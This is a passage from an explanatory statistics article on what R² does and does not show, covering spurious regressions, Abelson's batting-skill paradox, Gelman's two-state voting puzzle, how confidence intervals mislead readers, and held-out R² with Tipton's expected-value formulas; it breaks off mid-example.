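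The same problem is more obvious in series with a real trend. Reed College's *Regression with Stationary Time Series* predicts yearly attendance at American League baseball games from US economic output per person. Both grew over the decades, and R² is 0.939, but it is only 0.005 when the regression uses yearly changes in each. Granger and Newbold cite a similar result for an earlier study's model, which predicted UK consumption between 1947 and 1962 using the money stock and one category of spending. Adjusted R² was 0.99 for the levels and −0.03 for the changes.

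An R² near zero for the changes does not prove that two series are unrelated, because an effect may take several years to appear. Granger and Newbold suggested fitting both the original series and their changes, and interpreting the results together. They also pointed to a low Durbin–Watson statistic as a warning sign. The statistic is close to 2 when neighbouring residuals are unrelated and close to 0 when each residual is much like the last. It averaged 0.32 for regressions of one random walk on another and 2.00 for regressions of their changes. For consumption in the United Kingdom, it was 0.59 for the original series and 2.21 for the changes. They concluded that if the residuals are strongly related over time, something is wrong with the equation, whatever its R².

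### What adjusted R² corrects

The random-walk figures above are adjusted R² values, so adjustment did not prevent them. The correction factor, (n − 1)/(n − p − 1), depends only on the numbers of cases and predictors, so it can't correct for a narrow range of X, a curved relationship or residuals that are related over time. For the 15,494 women, the factor is 1.00006, so R² stays at 0.17.

Adjusted R² helps with surplus predictors. With 10 pure-noise predictors and 50 independent cases, R² averages 10/49, or about 0.20, over many samples, while adjusted R² averages zero. This protection weakens when researchers try many predictors and keep the ones that seem to work. Adjusted R² rises whenever a new predictor's coefficient is larger than its standard error, which happens about a third of the time with a useless predictor.

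### Ways to raise R² without learning anything

King mockingly advised political scientists who only want a high R² to choose predictors that closely resemble the outcome. The best predictor is the outcome itself, which gives an R² of 1. Earlier values of the outcome also work well. If unemployment this year has a correlation of 0.95 with unemployment last year, last year's figure alone gives an R² of 0.90. That might be useful for a forecast, but it doesn't explain why unemployment is high or low.

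A predictor that nearly duplicates the outcome is harder to spot when the two have different names. Williams mentions survey questions that measure almost the same attitude. Predicting the answers to one from another can give a high R² without explaining where the attitude comes from. Williams also warns against using the consequences of an outcome to predict it, since they may predict it very well without causing it.

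King also suggests adding or deleting observations so that the predictor varies more. Suppose b, v and s are all 1 and X is normally distributed, so that R² is 0.5. A researcher who discards every case within one standard deviation of the mean of X loses about 68% of the data. The variance of X among the remaining cases is about 2.5, and R² rises to 0.72. The slope and the typical error do not change, but the slope estimate is less precise because it uses so much less data.

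Leaving out the intercept can have a still larger effect if the software then uses zero as the baseline. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* shows the reported R² for the 15,494 women rising from 0.17 to 0.962. R² measured against the mean falls to 0.126, and the slope drops from 0.737 to 0.361 kg per centimetre. The new line has to predict a weight of zero at a height of zero, so it can't follow the data as closely.

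### Transformed outcomes

Researchers often replace an outcome with its logarithm when the values are very unequal or the errors grow with the predictions. Logarithms turn equal ratios into equal distances, so the gap between weights of 50 and 100 kg becomes as large as the gap between 100 and 200 kg. The baseline for R² changes with the outcome, so comparing R² for the logarithm of weight with R² for weight can't show which model is better.

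For the women, taking logarithms raises R² from 0.17 to 0.197 and makes the spread of the residuals more even. In Ford's simulation for the University of Virginia Library, the logarithms of the outcomes follow a straight line with constant noise, so the logarithmic model is correct by design. Its residuals look better than those of a line fitted to the original values, but R² falls from 0.061 to 0.054.

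One can compare such models fairly by converting the logarithmic predictions back to kilograms and measuring both models' errors in kilograms. But simply reversing the logarithm tends to give a typical weight that is below the average when a few people are very heavy.

### What a low or high R² still shows

A low R² is still informative, because it shows that the outcome varies a great deal around the model's predictions. Knowing a woman's height reduces the typical error in guessing her weight only from 12.1 to 11.0 kg, which is still too inaccurate for calculating a drug dose. Williams says that a low R² may point to poor measurement, missing variables or a relationship with the wrong shape. It is a reason to look for these problems, but it doesn't prove that the model has any of them, because the remaining variation may be random.

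The econometrician Arthur Goldberger went further in a 1991 textbook quoted in *Fun with R2*. He argued that a high R² is no evidence for a model and a low one is no evidence against it, because nothing in the standard regression model requires R² to be high. This is right for a theory that makes no prediction about the size of the noise. But if we know that our measurements of cubes are accurate to within 1%, an R² of 0.89 for a straight line counts against the line, because measurement error could not account for the unexplained 11% of the variance.

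The link King saw between a high R² and precise estimates is exact with one predictor, because F is then the square of t, the slope divided by its usual standard error. So among studies of the same size, a higher R² means a larger slope relative to its standard error. But in the data on the 15,494 women, t is 56 although R² is only 0.17, because the sample is so large. The link also doesn't help if the standard error is wrong, as it was for the random walks.

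### What to check instead

Shalizi has "never found a situation where it helped at all", and would leave R² out of the regression curriculum. He accepts that it can rank models of the same untransformed outcome on the same data, but the MSE does that just as well. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, instead keeps R² but recommends reporting it with the slope, its standard error and confidence interval, the intercept and a residual plot.

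A residual plot puts the model's predictions on the horizontal axis and the residuals on the vertical axis. If the model has the right form, the points should scatter around zero with no pattern. A U-shape, which Shalizi's straight line would produce, suggests the relationship is curved. A fan shape means the errors grow or shrink with the predictions. Plotting the residuals in time order can reveal the problem that Granger and Newbold found.

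In the regression of weight on height, the residuals spread out slightly as height increases, with a standard deviation of 9.5 kg in the shortest fifth of the women and 12.6 kg in the tallest fifth. The usual standard error assumes an even spread, so *Quantitative Methods in Finance* uses a version that doesn't, which is about 6.5% larger. It also tests for a curve by adding the square of height. With so many cases the curve is statistically significant, but R² rises only from 0.1700 to 0.1712. This small change in R² is useful because it shows that the curve hardly matters for prediction.

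Researchers should report the RMSE or the standard error of the regression for the size of the errors, and the slope with its confidence interval for the effect of height on weight. These figures depend on clean data. The women's heights come from a survey that records a missing height as 9999, which software reads as 999.9 cm. A scatter plot would show these codes and other impossible heights at once. If the researcher forgets to remove them, 57 more women enter the sample and the slope falls from 0.737 to 0.024 kg per centimetre.

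## The case that percentages of variance mislead readers

Some researchers accept how R² is calculated but object to its scale. A percentage of variance sounds like a share of importance, so people who read that a predictor explains 1% tend to conclude that it hardly matters. Robert Abelson, a psychologist at Yale University, drew the same conclusion until he argued with a colleague about baseball. Abelson said that chance events, such as windblown balls and slips in the mud, decide many games, and the colleague replied that good teams usually win.

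### Skill in a single at bat

Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, asked how much of the variance in the outcome of a single at bat, one batter's turn to try for a hit, comes from differences in skill among major-league players. A player's batting average is the share of at bats that end in a hit. Abelson assumed that the players' true averages have a mean of 0.270 and a standard deviation of 0.025.

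The outcome is 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise. If the probability of a hit is p, the best prediction is p, and the error is 1 − p after a hit and −p after a failure. The average squared error, which is also the variance, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

For a player chosen at random p is 0.270, so the total variance is 0.270 × 0.730, or 0.1971. The variance of the true averages is 0.025², or 0.000625. Therefore

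R² = 0.000625 / 0.1971 = 0.0032

Batting skill explains about a third of 1% of the variance in whether a batter gets a hit in a single at-bat. Knowing exactly how good the batter is lowers the root-mean-square error of the prediction only from 0.4440 to 0.4433.

Abelson then asked the graduate students and faculty of Yale's psychology department to estimate the figure, telling them not to answer if they knew nothing about baseball or about explained variance. The median of the 61 answers was 25%, roughly 75 times too high. More than 90% of the answers were at least 15 times too high, and only one was too low.

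The assumptions can't account for the gap. Lifetime averages of regular players active in 1983 had a standard deviation of 0.021, and doubling that to 0.042 leaves R² below 1%. Abelson's colleague asked whether the difference between George Brett, a star hitter, and Len Sakata, a weak one, amounted to nothing. If half the at bats go to players who average 0.320 and half to players who average 0.220, R² is only 1.3%, although the better players get about 45% more hits.

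### How small effects add up

Abelson's explanation was that a player's success depends on a whole season, and skill affects every at bat in it. Luck varies from one at bat to the next and partly cancels out, while skill keeps pushing in the same direction. If e is the variance due to luck in one at bat and k is the variance of true averages, the average of m at bats has a luck variance of e/m. The share that skill explains is then

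R² for m at bats = k / (k + e/m)

With k at 0.000625 and e at 0.1965, the share grows as follows.

| At bats per player | Share of variance explained by skill |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 100 | 24% |
| 400 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 76% |

The psychologists' median guess of 25% would have been right for results over about 105 at bats, roughly a fifth of a regular player's season. Over 500 at bats, a 0.320 hitter can expect 160 hits and a 0.220 hitter 110. Luck typically moves each total by about 10 hits, so the weaker player will almost never finish ahead.

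Skill also matters more for teams because a run often takes several hits close together. Three 0.320 hitters in a row all get hits about 3.3% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for three 0.220 hitters. The better players are about 1.5 times as likely to get one hit, but about three times as likely to get three in a row.

James Hanley, a biostatistician at McGill University, thought Abelson had made the result look stranger than it was. In *At Variance*, a reply he drafted in 1986 but never submitted to a journal, Hanley compared judging a batter by a single at bat to judging a student by one of the 2,000 multiple-choice questions the student answered over four years. No researcher would measure ability that way. Hanley also suspected the psychologists would have given different estimates if Abelson had asked about "batting averages" instead of "skill differentials", or asked how much of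 the variance was unexplained.

Hanley attributes the low figure to recording a single yes-or-no outcome. Measurements such as height tend to gather around their mean, but a hit is always 1 and a failure always 0, so a straight line can't pass close to both sets of points. Hanley ran ten simulations of one at bat for each of 21 players whose true averages ranged from 0.220 to 0.320. In four of the ten plots, the fitted line sloped the wrong way, with better players appearing to do worse.

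Hanley also asked how many at bats it takes to tell a 0.320 hitter from a 0.220 hitter. With one at bat each, the players have the same result about 60% of the time. When the results differ, the weaker player gets the hit in about 37% of cases. The chance of picking the wrong player as the better one is about 20% after 25 at bats each and 5% after 100.

By contrast, Hanley gives figures for a lung test that measures how much air a person can force out in one second. True differences between people have a standard deviation of 0.5 litres, and repeated tests on one person have a standard deviation of 0.2 litres. By the same formula, true differences account for 86% of the variance in single test results and 97% of the variance in averages of five tests.

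Abelson and Hanley agree on the arithmetic but give different advice. Abelson told researchers not to scorn a tiny R² if the effect is reliably above zero and can accumulate. Hanley worried that this would encourage them to measure people badly, and urged them to average each person's results before explaining the differences between people. Suppose a study compares left-handed and right-handed batters using so few at bats that true averages account for only 25% of the variance in the recorded ones. It would need 100 players in each group to match a study with complete records and 25 players in each group.

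### When small effects stay small

Averaging raises R² only if the unexplained part changes from one occasion to the next. If some of it stays the same, with variance c, the formula becomes k / (k + c + e/m), and R² cannot exceed k / (k + c) however many times the measurement is repeated. Height explains 17% of the variance in the weights of the 15,494 women in the previous section. Weighing each woman 400 times would hardly raise R², because a woman who is 10 kg heavier than others of her height will still be about 10 kg heavier the next day.

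Abelson gives summary measures of personality as another example. Such a score already describes how someone behaves in general, so if it explains 2% of the differences in another lasting trait, that percentage will not grow over repeated occasions.

A small R² is also the right figure for a one-time decision. Abelson imagines a manager who needs a hit at a crucial moment and must choose a substitute batter. Skill differences account for a third of 1% of the variance in whether the batter gets a hit, or 1.3% if the choice is between very good and very poor hitters. The manager should still send in the better hitter, since a 32% chance of a hit is better than a 22% chance and requires nothing extra, but the manager can't control most of what determines the outcome.

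Repeated effects do not always accumulate either. Abelson lists advertising and educational programmes as processes whose effects might accumulate. But if the tenth showing of an advertisement adds nothing to the effect of the first nine, a long campaign will have much less than ten or a hundred times the effect of one showing. Researchers have to measure accumulation over time, because R² from a single exposure contains no information about it.

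### Two states and their voters

*This well-known paradox of R-squared is still buggin me* (Gelman, 2024) gives a political version of the puzzle. Democrats win 55% of the two-party vote in one state, and Republicans win 55% in another state of equal size. The politics of the two states are very different, yet a voter's state explains 1% of the variance in votes.

If a Republican vote counts as 1 and a Democratic vote as 0, half of all votes are 1, and their standard deviation is 0.5. The best prediction for each vote is the state's Republican share, which is 0.45 in one state and 0.55 in the other. Each is 0.05 from the overall average, so the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.05, and R² is 0.05²/0.5², or 0.01. For states that split 70–30 in opposite directions, R² is 0.2²/0.5², or 0.16.

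If two states have the same number of voters, and one votes 70% Republican and the other 30%, state explains 16% of the variance in individual votes, a figure Gelman found surprisingly low. Yet the odds of a Republican vote are 5.4 times as high in the first state as in the second, and guessing each vote from the state alone would be right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Gelman suggested that the individual voter is usually the wrong unit, because people who study elections care about totals. By the same formula used for at bats, the state explains about half of the variance in Republican share among random samples of 100 voters from each 55–45 state, and 91% among samples of 1,000. In a full count of millions of votes, the winner is certain. Real elections are less certain because a recession or a scandal can move many voters in a state together, and averaging over voters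 does not remove a shift they share.

### What squaring does to small contributions

Gelman was not satisfied with this answer, and later added a note crediting the explanation to a commenter, Mathias. Mathias, whose article on the subject was accepted by *Psychological Methods*, argued that the low figure comes from squaring and would appear even without averaging over people.

Mathias gives the example of a measuring device with two independent sources of error, whose standard deviations are 1 and 9. Their variances are 1 and 81, so the smaller source explains 1/82 of the total variance, or 1.2%, and the larger one explains 98.8%. The larger source is nine times the size of the smaller one on the scale of the measurements, but its share of the variance is 81 times as large.

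The simplest way to undo the squaring is to report r, the square root of R². In a least-squares fit, r is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by the standard deviation of the outcomes. For the 55–45 states, r is 0.10, which is also the difference between the two states' Republican shares. Mathias proposes another measure, the standard deviation of the predictions divided by the sum of the standard deviations of the predictions and the errors. In the device example, this gives 10% for the smaller source and 90% for the larger, in proportion to their sizes.

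Another option is to calculate the percentage by which a model reduces the RMSE. The model's RMSE equals the baseline's RMSE multiplied by √(1 − R²), so the reduction is 1 − √(1 − R²).

| Prediction | R² | r | Mathias's measure | Reduction in RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at bat, from skill | 0.3% | 0.06 | 5% | 0.2% |
| One vote, 55–45 states | 1% | 0.10 | 9% | 0.5% |
| One vote, 70–30 states | 16% | 0.40 | 30% | 8% |
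| Device error, from the smaller source | 1.2% | 0.11 | 10% | 0.6% |
| Device error, from the larger source | 98.8% | 0.99 | 90% | 89% |
| A woman's weight, from her height | 17% | 0.41 | 31% | 9% |

The last three columns all use standard deviations, but they support different complaints about R². R² makes weak predictors look weaker than r or Mathias's measure does, but stronger than the reduction in RMSE does. Knowing a woman's height reduces the typical error in guessing her weight by 9%, so the R² of 17% overstates how much height helps with that guess.

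Variances also have an advantage over standard deviations because the variances of independent parts add up. Suppose an error comes from three independent sources with standard deviations of 3, 4 and 12. The total variance is 9 + 16 + 144 = 169, and the sources explain 5%, 9% and 85% of it, which add up to 100% apart from rounding. Mathias's measure gives 19%, 24% and 71%, a total of 114%. That measure is useful for comparing one model with everything left over, but it can't divide an outcome among several causes the way Wright wanted to divide the coat patterns of guinea pigs.

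### Correlations as success rates

The match between r and the difference in vote shares underlies a well-known way to present small correlations. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal and the statistician Donald Rubin, who had published an example similar to Gelman's in 1979, later proposed showing any correlation as two success rates, 50% plus half of r and 50% minus half of r. A treatment whose correlation with recovery is 0.32 explains only about 10% of the variance, but in their display 66% of treated patients recover, compared with 34% of untreated patients, which few people would call a small effect.

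Critics of the display object that these are the real rates only if the two groups are the same size and half of all cases succeed. For two equal groups whose success rates differ by d and average p,

r = d / (2√(p(1 − p)))

The divisor is 1 when p is 0.5 and shrinks as p moves toward 0 or 1. In Hanley's example, half the population smokes, and 9% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers get lung cancer. Here p is 0.05 and d is 0.08, so r is 0.18 and R² is 3.4%. The display would show these rates as 59% and 41%, which more than doubles the difference, from 8 percentage points to 18, and cuts the ratio from 9 to about 1.4.

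The display is also inaccurate for outcomes measured on a continuous scale. The correlation between height and weight among the women is 0.41, which the display would turn into 71% and 29%. If height and weight jointly followed a normal distribution, about 64% of the taller half would be heavier than the median woman, not the 71% a reader might naturally infer.

When the outcome is yes or no, the simplest solution is to report the two rates. In Hanley's example, readers can work out both the difference and the ratio from lung cancer rates of 9% in smokers and 1% in nonsmokers, but not from "3.4% of the variance". The low R² does correctly reflect how poorly smoking predicts which individuals will get lung cancer, since 91% of the smokers don't. But for a health service responsible for 100,000 smokers, the same rates mean about 8,000 extra cases.

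### Economists who overlook the noise

Abelson took the psychologists' guess of 25% as a sign that they understood the long-run value of skill. The guess is also a sign that they thought a single at bat was far more predictable than it is. Gelman noticed the same mistake with voters. If all we know about someone is that they live in New Jersey or Texas, we tend to give that fact too much weight and forget how much people within a state differ.

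Training in statistics doesn't remove the problem. In *The illusion of predictability* (2012), Soyer and Hogarth asked 257 academic economists to make predictions from the results of a simple regression. The 2010 working paper, *Econometrics and decision making*, describes the set-up, in which a person chooses an amount X, which is costly, and receives a payoff Y. In one version, the fitted line from 1,000 observations is 0.32 + 1.001X, the standard error of the slope is 0.033, the standard deviation of Y is 40.78, and R² is 0.50. The other version has almost the same line but more noise, with an R² of 0.25.

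One question was how large X must be for a 95% chance of a positive payoff. The answer depends on the standard error of the regression, which the economists could calculate as 40.78 × √(1 − 0.50), or about 29. A normally distributed error falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below zero only 5% of the time, so the predicted payoff has to be at least 1.645 × 29, or about 48, which requires an X of about 47. With an X of 10, the chance of a positive payoff is about 64%.

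In another question, the economists had to say how large X must be for a 95% chance of a higher payoff than someone who chooses zero. Both payoffs are now uncertain, which raises the answer to about 67. They also had to give the probability that someone with an X of 1 gets more than 0.936, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the slope. The expected payoff is about 1.3 and the typical error is 29, so the probability is about 51%.

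Each economist saw one of six presentations. Some had the usual tabulated statistics, some added a scatter plot and the standard error of the regression, and some had only the scatter plot. The table shows the percentage of answers that were badly wrong.

| Information | R² | X below 10 for a positive payoff | X below 10 to beat someone at zero | Probability above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 0.50 | 72% | 68% | 60% |
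| Statistics | 0.25 | 67% | 70% | 63% |
| Statistics, plot and standard error | 0.50 | 61% | 67% | 63% |
| Statistics, plot and standard error | 0.25 | 41% | 47% | 49% |
| Plot only | 0.50 | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| Plot only | 0.25 | 7% | 15% | 7% |

Most economists who saw the usual table answered as if the only uncertainty were about the slope. Because the slope was certainly positive, they thought a small X would almost guarantee a positive payoff. Those who saw only the plot did far better and finished in about 6 minutes instead of 11, even though many complained that they didn't have enough information.

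Soyer and Hogarth found no link between accuracy and either academic rank or how often people used regression. Among those who saw statistics, 35% answered correctly overall, compared with 51% of the econometricians and 7 of the 11 statisticians.

Only 9% of the 3,013 economists they invited completed the survey, so the error rates may not hold for the whole profession. The comparison between presentations is more reliable, because they went down an alphabetical list and assigned the invited economists to the six groups in rotation.

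The experiment is weak evidence that R² itself misleads people. Everyone who saw statistics saw R², so we can't tell how they would have answered without it. Their answers were about equally wrong when R² was 0.50 and when it was 0.25, which suggests that they ignored it. They could have calculated the size of the noise from R² and the standard deviation of Y.

### Confidence intervals and individual outcomes

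The economists mistook a precise estimate of the average for an accurate prediction of a single case. In their data, a 95% confidence interval for the average payoff at an average X runs from about 49 to 53. A prediction interval, the range that should contain 95% of individual payoffs, runs from about −6 to 108. *Dispersion vs Disparity* (2022) points out that confidence intervals shrink as the sample grows, so two groups can look completely separate on a chart even if their members overlap almost entirely.

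*How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) found that participants who saw confidence intervals overestimated a treatment's effect and were willing to pay more for the treatment than those who saw prediction intervals. In a second experiment, rescaling the chart's axis reduced the error, but prediction intervals and animations of possible individual outcomes reduced it more.

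The same happens with experts. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered experiments, with plans fixed in advance, on medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Participants saw the same findings but were randomly assigned to see the uncertainty of the average, the spread of individual outcomes, or both. Many who saw only the uncertainty of the average greatly overestimated the effects of treatments. Adding the spread of outcomes made judgements more accurate and, on average, did not seem to change participants' other impressions of the results.

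Hiding the spread can also change how people explain a difference between social groups. In *Dispersion vs Disparity*, participants agreed more strongly that group members' personal traits were responsible for the difference when a chart showed only averages than when it included prediction intervals.

These experiments support using R² when the question is about individuals. When an R² of 0.01 appears beside a narrow confidence interval, readers can see that even a very certain finding will be of little use for predicting a single case.

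### King's scatter-plot conjecture

King preferred the standard error of the regression for this purpose and conjectured that readers who know it could redraw the scatter plot more accurately than readers who know R². The conjecture is plausible because the standard error takes less work to use. Given the regression line and a standard error of 29, a reader can place about 95% of the points within 57 units above or below the line. A reader given R² instead would first have to calculate the standard error, which also requires the standard deviation of Y.

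Papers often omit that standard deviation. Soyer and Hogarth examined 111 studies that used linear regression and were published in four leading economics journals between 1998 and 2007. About 80% reported R², but only 59% reported both R² and the standard deviation of the outcome. Just 9% gave the standard error of the regression, and 38% included a scatter plot.

Their experiment tests the conjecture only indirectly. With results for the two levels of R² combined, showing the standard error and the plot together lowered the share of badly wrong answers from 70% to 53% on the question about a positive payoff. The share fell from 69% to 58% and from 61% to 57% on the other two questions, but those differences could easily be due to chance. Even if the standard error accounts for the whole improvement, about half of the economists who saw it still ignored the noise. Removing the coefficients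 improved the answers much more.

A direct test would give one group the line and the standard error, give another group the line, R² and the standard deviation of Y, and ask both groups to draw the points. Soyer and Hogarth did not think journals could publish plots without statistics, because their respondents disliked that format so much. They proposed that authors link to online simulations instead, so that readers could choose a value of X and see how widely the payoffs vary.

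## The case for judging only by held-out data

The plots and statistics that Soyer and Hogarth showed to economists all described the data used to fit the line. Researchers in machine learning and forecasting usually want to know how accurate a model is on new cases. Many of them disregard in-sample R² and report only held-out R², which they calculate from data not used to fit the model.

### Why in-sample R² is too high

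A least-squares line fits its own sample more closely than the true relationship does, because it also fits the sample's noise. New cases have different noise, so fitting the original noise makes the line's errors on them larger. This is overfitting, and statisticians call the resulting gap between in-sample and held-out accuracy "optimism".

Let s be the variance of the noise around the true relationship. For a least-squares model with n cases, p predictors and an intercept, the errors are on average

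in-sample MSE = s × (n − p − 1) / n

held-out MSE = s × n / (n − p − 1)

The second formula assumes that no case has unusual predictor values. With 100 cases, 10 predictors and s at 0.8, the in-sample MSE is about 0.71 and the held-out MSE is about 0.90. The fitted model appears to predict better than the true relationship would when judged in-sample, but it predicts worse on held-out data. With 10,000 cases, both figures would be within about 0.1% of 0.8.

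Adjusted R² removes only the first of these two errors. It estimates the population R², which measures how well the true coefficients would predict the outcome. Researchers have only estimated coefficients, so their models will usually predict new cases less accurately than adjusted R² suggests.

### Calculating held-out R²

The simplest method is to set some cases aside as a test set, fit the model to the rest (the training data), and compare its errors on the test set with a baseline's. If there are too few cases to set some aside, researchers use cross-validation. They divide the data into parts, called folds, and predict each fold with a model fitted to the others, which gives every case a held-out prediction.

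In leave-one-out cross-validation, each fold is a single case. The table shows the results for the five points from the first section, whose least-squares line had an in-sample R² of 0.6.

| x | y | Prediction from all five cases | Prediction from the other four | Squared error | Mean of the other four | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.50 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.4 | 3.14 | 0.73 | 4.00 | 0 |
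| 3 | 5 | 4.0 | 3.75 | 1.56 | 3.75 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.6 | 4.86 | 0.73 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.2 | 5.50 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 1.56 |
| Total | | | | 7.28 | | 9.38 |

The line's squared errors now add up to 7.28, about three times the in-sample total of 2.4. More than half of the new total comes from the first case. The best line fitted without that case is 3.8 + 0.2x, which predicts 4 where the outcome is 2, a squared error of 4.

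If the baseline is the mean of the other four cases, held-out R² is 1 − 7.28/9.38, or 0.22. If it is the mean of all five, whose squared errors total 6, R² is 1 − 7.28/6, or −0.21. The line's predictions are the same in both calculations, so whether it seems to predict better than the mean depends only on which mean is used as the baseline.

A held-out R² is negative when the baseline predicts the held-out data better than the model does. *The out-of-sample R²* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) gives three possible reasons: the predictors contain too little information about the outcome, the sample is too small to fit the model accurately, or the model is unsuitable for the task. A negative value therefore does not prove that the predictors and the outcome are unrelated.

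### Three baselines

Hawinkel and colleagues define held-out R² by comparing two ways of predicting new cases, both fitted to the same training data. One uses the predictors and the other uses only the training mean. Because the training mean is an estimate, its average squared error on new cases is slightly larger than the variance of the outcome, by a factor of (n + 1)/n, where n is the number of training cases. The advantage of this baseline is that a forecaster could have used it.

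Other researchers use the mean of the test data as the baseline, which nobody could have known in advance. No other single number gives a smaller total squared error on the test cases, so this baseline never gives a higher R² than the training mean. The difference is negligible in a large test set but serious in a small one. If a test set has m independent cases, even a forecaster who predicted the exact population mean every time would have squared errors about m/(m − 1) times as large as the baseline's, giving an R² of about −1/(m − 1).

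*Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure* (2026), a study of investment forecasts, compares each prediction with the mean of the four quarterly outcomes in the test year. It acknowledges that this baseline uses test-set information and that the R² does not measure improvement over a training-set baseline. If quarterly investment varied independently around a fixed level, predicting that exact level would still give an R² of about −0.33.

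In forecasting, the usual baseline is the historical mean, the average of all outcomes up to the date of the forecast. Some studies of stock returns use a prediction of zero instead. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) does so in its main results to avoid the noise in estimating a historical mean. Its appendix reports that R² is generally lower when the historical mean is the baseline, so the historical mean was harder to beat in those data.

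### How much held-out R² to expect

A low held-out R² may come from weak predictors or from a study too small to use them well. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, derives a formula that helps to separate the two before anyone has collected an outcome. It applies to least squares with leave-one-out cross-validation:

expected held-out R² ≈ (nψ − 1) / (n − 1)

ψ = ρ² − (1 − ρ²)(p + 1) / [(n − p − 1)D*]

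Here ρ² is the population R², which the researcher has to assume, as one assumes an effect size when planning an experiment. The rest of ψ accounts for the error from estimating the coefficients. This error is proportional to the noise, 1 − ρ², and to the number of coefficients, p + 1. It falls as the number of cases minus the number of coefficients, n − p − 1, rises. The final figure includes a small correction to ψ because Tipton's baseline is the mean of all n cases, including the one being predicted.

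D* depends on leverage, which measures how strongly a case's own outcome pulls the fitted line towards itself. Cases with unusual predictor values have high leverage. In the five-point example, leverage is 0.6 for the first and last cases and 0.2 for the middle one. The held-out error is always the in-sample residual divided by one minus the leverage, so the first case, with a residual of −0.8, has a held-out error of −0.8/0.4 = −2. D* is 1 if every case has the same leverage, and gets closer to 0 as leverage becomes more uneven.

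For 100 cases, 10 predictors, even leverage and a population R² of 0.20,

ψ = 0.20 − 0.80 × 11/89 = 0.101

and the expected held-out R² is (10.1 − 1)/99, or about 0.09. The expected in-sample R² is about 0.28. So two researchers could study the same relationship with the same data and report values that differ by a factor of three, neither of which is close to 0.20.

Setting the formula to zero gives the population R² at which the model is expected to do only as well as the mean:

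break-even ρ² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) × (p + 1) / [(p + 1) + (n − p − 1)D*]

With these numbers, the break-even value is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.11, or about 0.12. If the 10 predictors explained 10% of the variance in the population, least squares would on average predict worse than the mean, even though the predictors are informative. If the baseline were the mean of the other 99 cases, the break-even value would be about 0.10. The table shows how the figures change with the number of cases.

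| Cases | Expected in-sample R² | Expected held-out R² | Break-even population R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.36 | −0.05 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

Uneven leverage can lower the expected held-out R² as much as a smaller sample can. In Tipton's examples with 100 cases and 10 predictors, D* averages 0.75 when the predictors are skewed, meaning that a few cases have very large values. It averages 0.55 when the predictors are also strongly correlated. In the worked example, these values of D* would reduce the expected held-out R² from 0.09 to 0.06 and 0.01, respectively.

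Tipton checked the formula on simulated data. With at least two cases per coefficient, its median error was 0.029 for 30 cases and 0.001 for 600. It is less accurate when the number of coefficients approaches the number of cases. It also gives only an average, so a study's model exactly at the break-even point will predict better than the mean in about half of samples.

### Predicting sociability from smartphones

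Tipton applied the formulas to data from a 2020 study by Stachl and colleagues, who tried to predict personality from 1,821 measures of how 624 people used their smartphones. Tipton predicted one trait, sociability, for the 620 people with complete background data. With all 1,821 measures, least squares fits these people's scores perfectly, giving an in-sample R² of 1, but it predicts new people's scores far worse than guessing the mean does.

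Tipton also tested random subsets of the measures and compared least squares with ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients and so pulls them all towards zero. The break-even values in the table use only the smartphone measures, while the estimates of the population R² also use the sociability scores.

| Measures | Method | Break-even population R² | Estimated population R² (95% interval) | Held-out R² |
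|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Least squares | 0.061 | 0.058 (0.023 to 0.105) | −0.009 |
| 25 | Ridge | 0.014 | 0.058 (0.023 to 0.105) | 0.032 |
| 100 | Least squares | 0.361 | 0.134 (0.073 to 0.199) | −0.171 |
| 100 | Ridge | 0.025 | 0.134 (0.073 to 0.199) | 0.079 |
| 600 | Least squares | 0.994 | 0.048 (0 to 0.448) | −155 |
| 600 | Ridge | 0.043 | 0.048 (0 to 0.448) | 0.051 |
| 1,821 | Ridge | 0.053 | 0.221 (0.133 to 0.324) | 0.088 |

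With 100 measures, least squares would need a population R² of at least 0.361, but anything above 0.2 is hard to reconcile with the data. A researcher who saw only the held-out value of −0.171 might conclude that smartphone use doesn't predict sociability, but ridge regression gets 0.079 from the same measures and people.

A few people with unusual data cause much of the trouble. D* is only 0.35 for the 100 measures. One person has a leverage of 0.993, so leaving that person out of the fit multiplies their residual by about 140. Many measures were missing for most participants, and the analysis filled the gaps with the median, which left a handful of people far from everyone else. Replacing each measure with a rank-based version raises D* to 0.96 and the held-out R² for least squares to 0.004, and it lowers the break-even value to 0.170.

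With 100 measures, the least-squares predictions have a correlation of 0.24 with the held-out scores, even though their R² is negative, because they tend to put people in the right order but exaggerate the differences between them. Ridge regression shrinks the predictions, and its R² then equals its squared correlation, 0.079.

These results count against treating held-out R² as the only figure that matters. Tipton estimates that all 1,821 measures account for about 22% of the variance in sociability in the population, assuming that many measures each have a small effect. This is an estimate of how closely phone use and sociability are related. Ridge regression recovers about 9% with 620 people, a figure that depends on the method and the sample and should rise with more participants. Differences in held-out R² between studies of different sizes therefore partly reflect sample size.

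### One fold with an R² of −8

Held-out R² can also be misleading about the prediction it is supposed to measure. The methods paper *Putting Psychology to the Test* includes a figure based on Many Labs, a project in which laboratories around the world repeated published psychology experiments. In one experiment, participants imagined having a ticket to see their favourite football team on a freezing day. Some imagined they had paid for the ticket and others that it was free, and all rated from 1 to 9 how likely they were to go.

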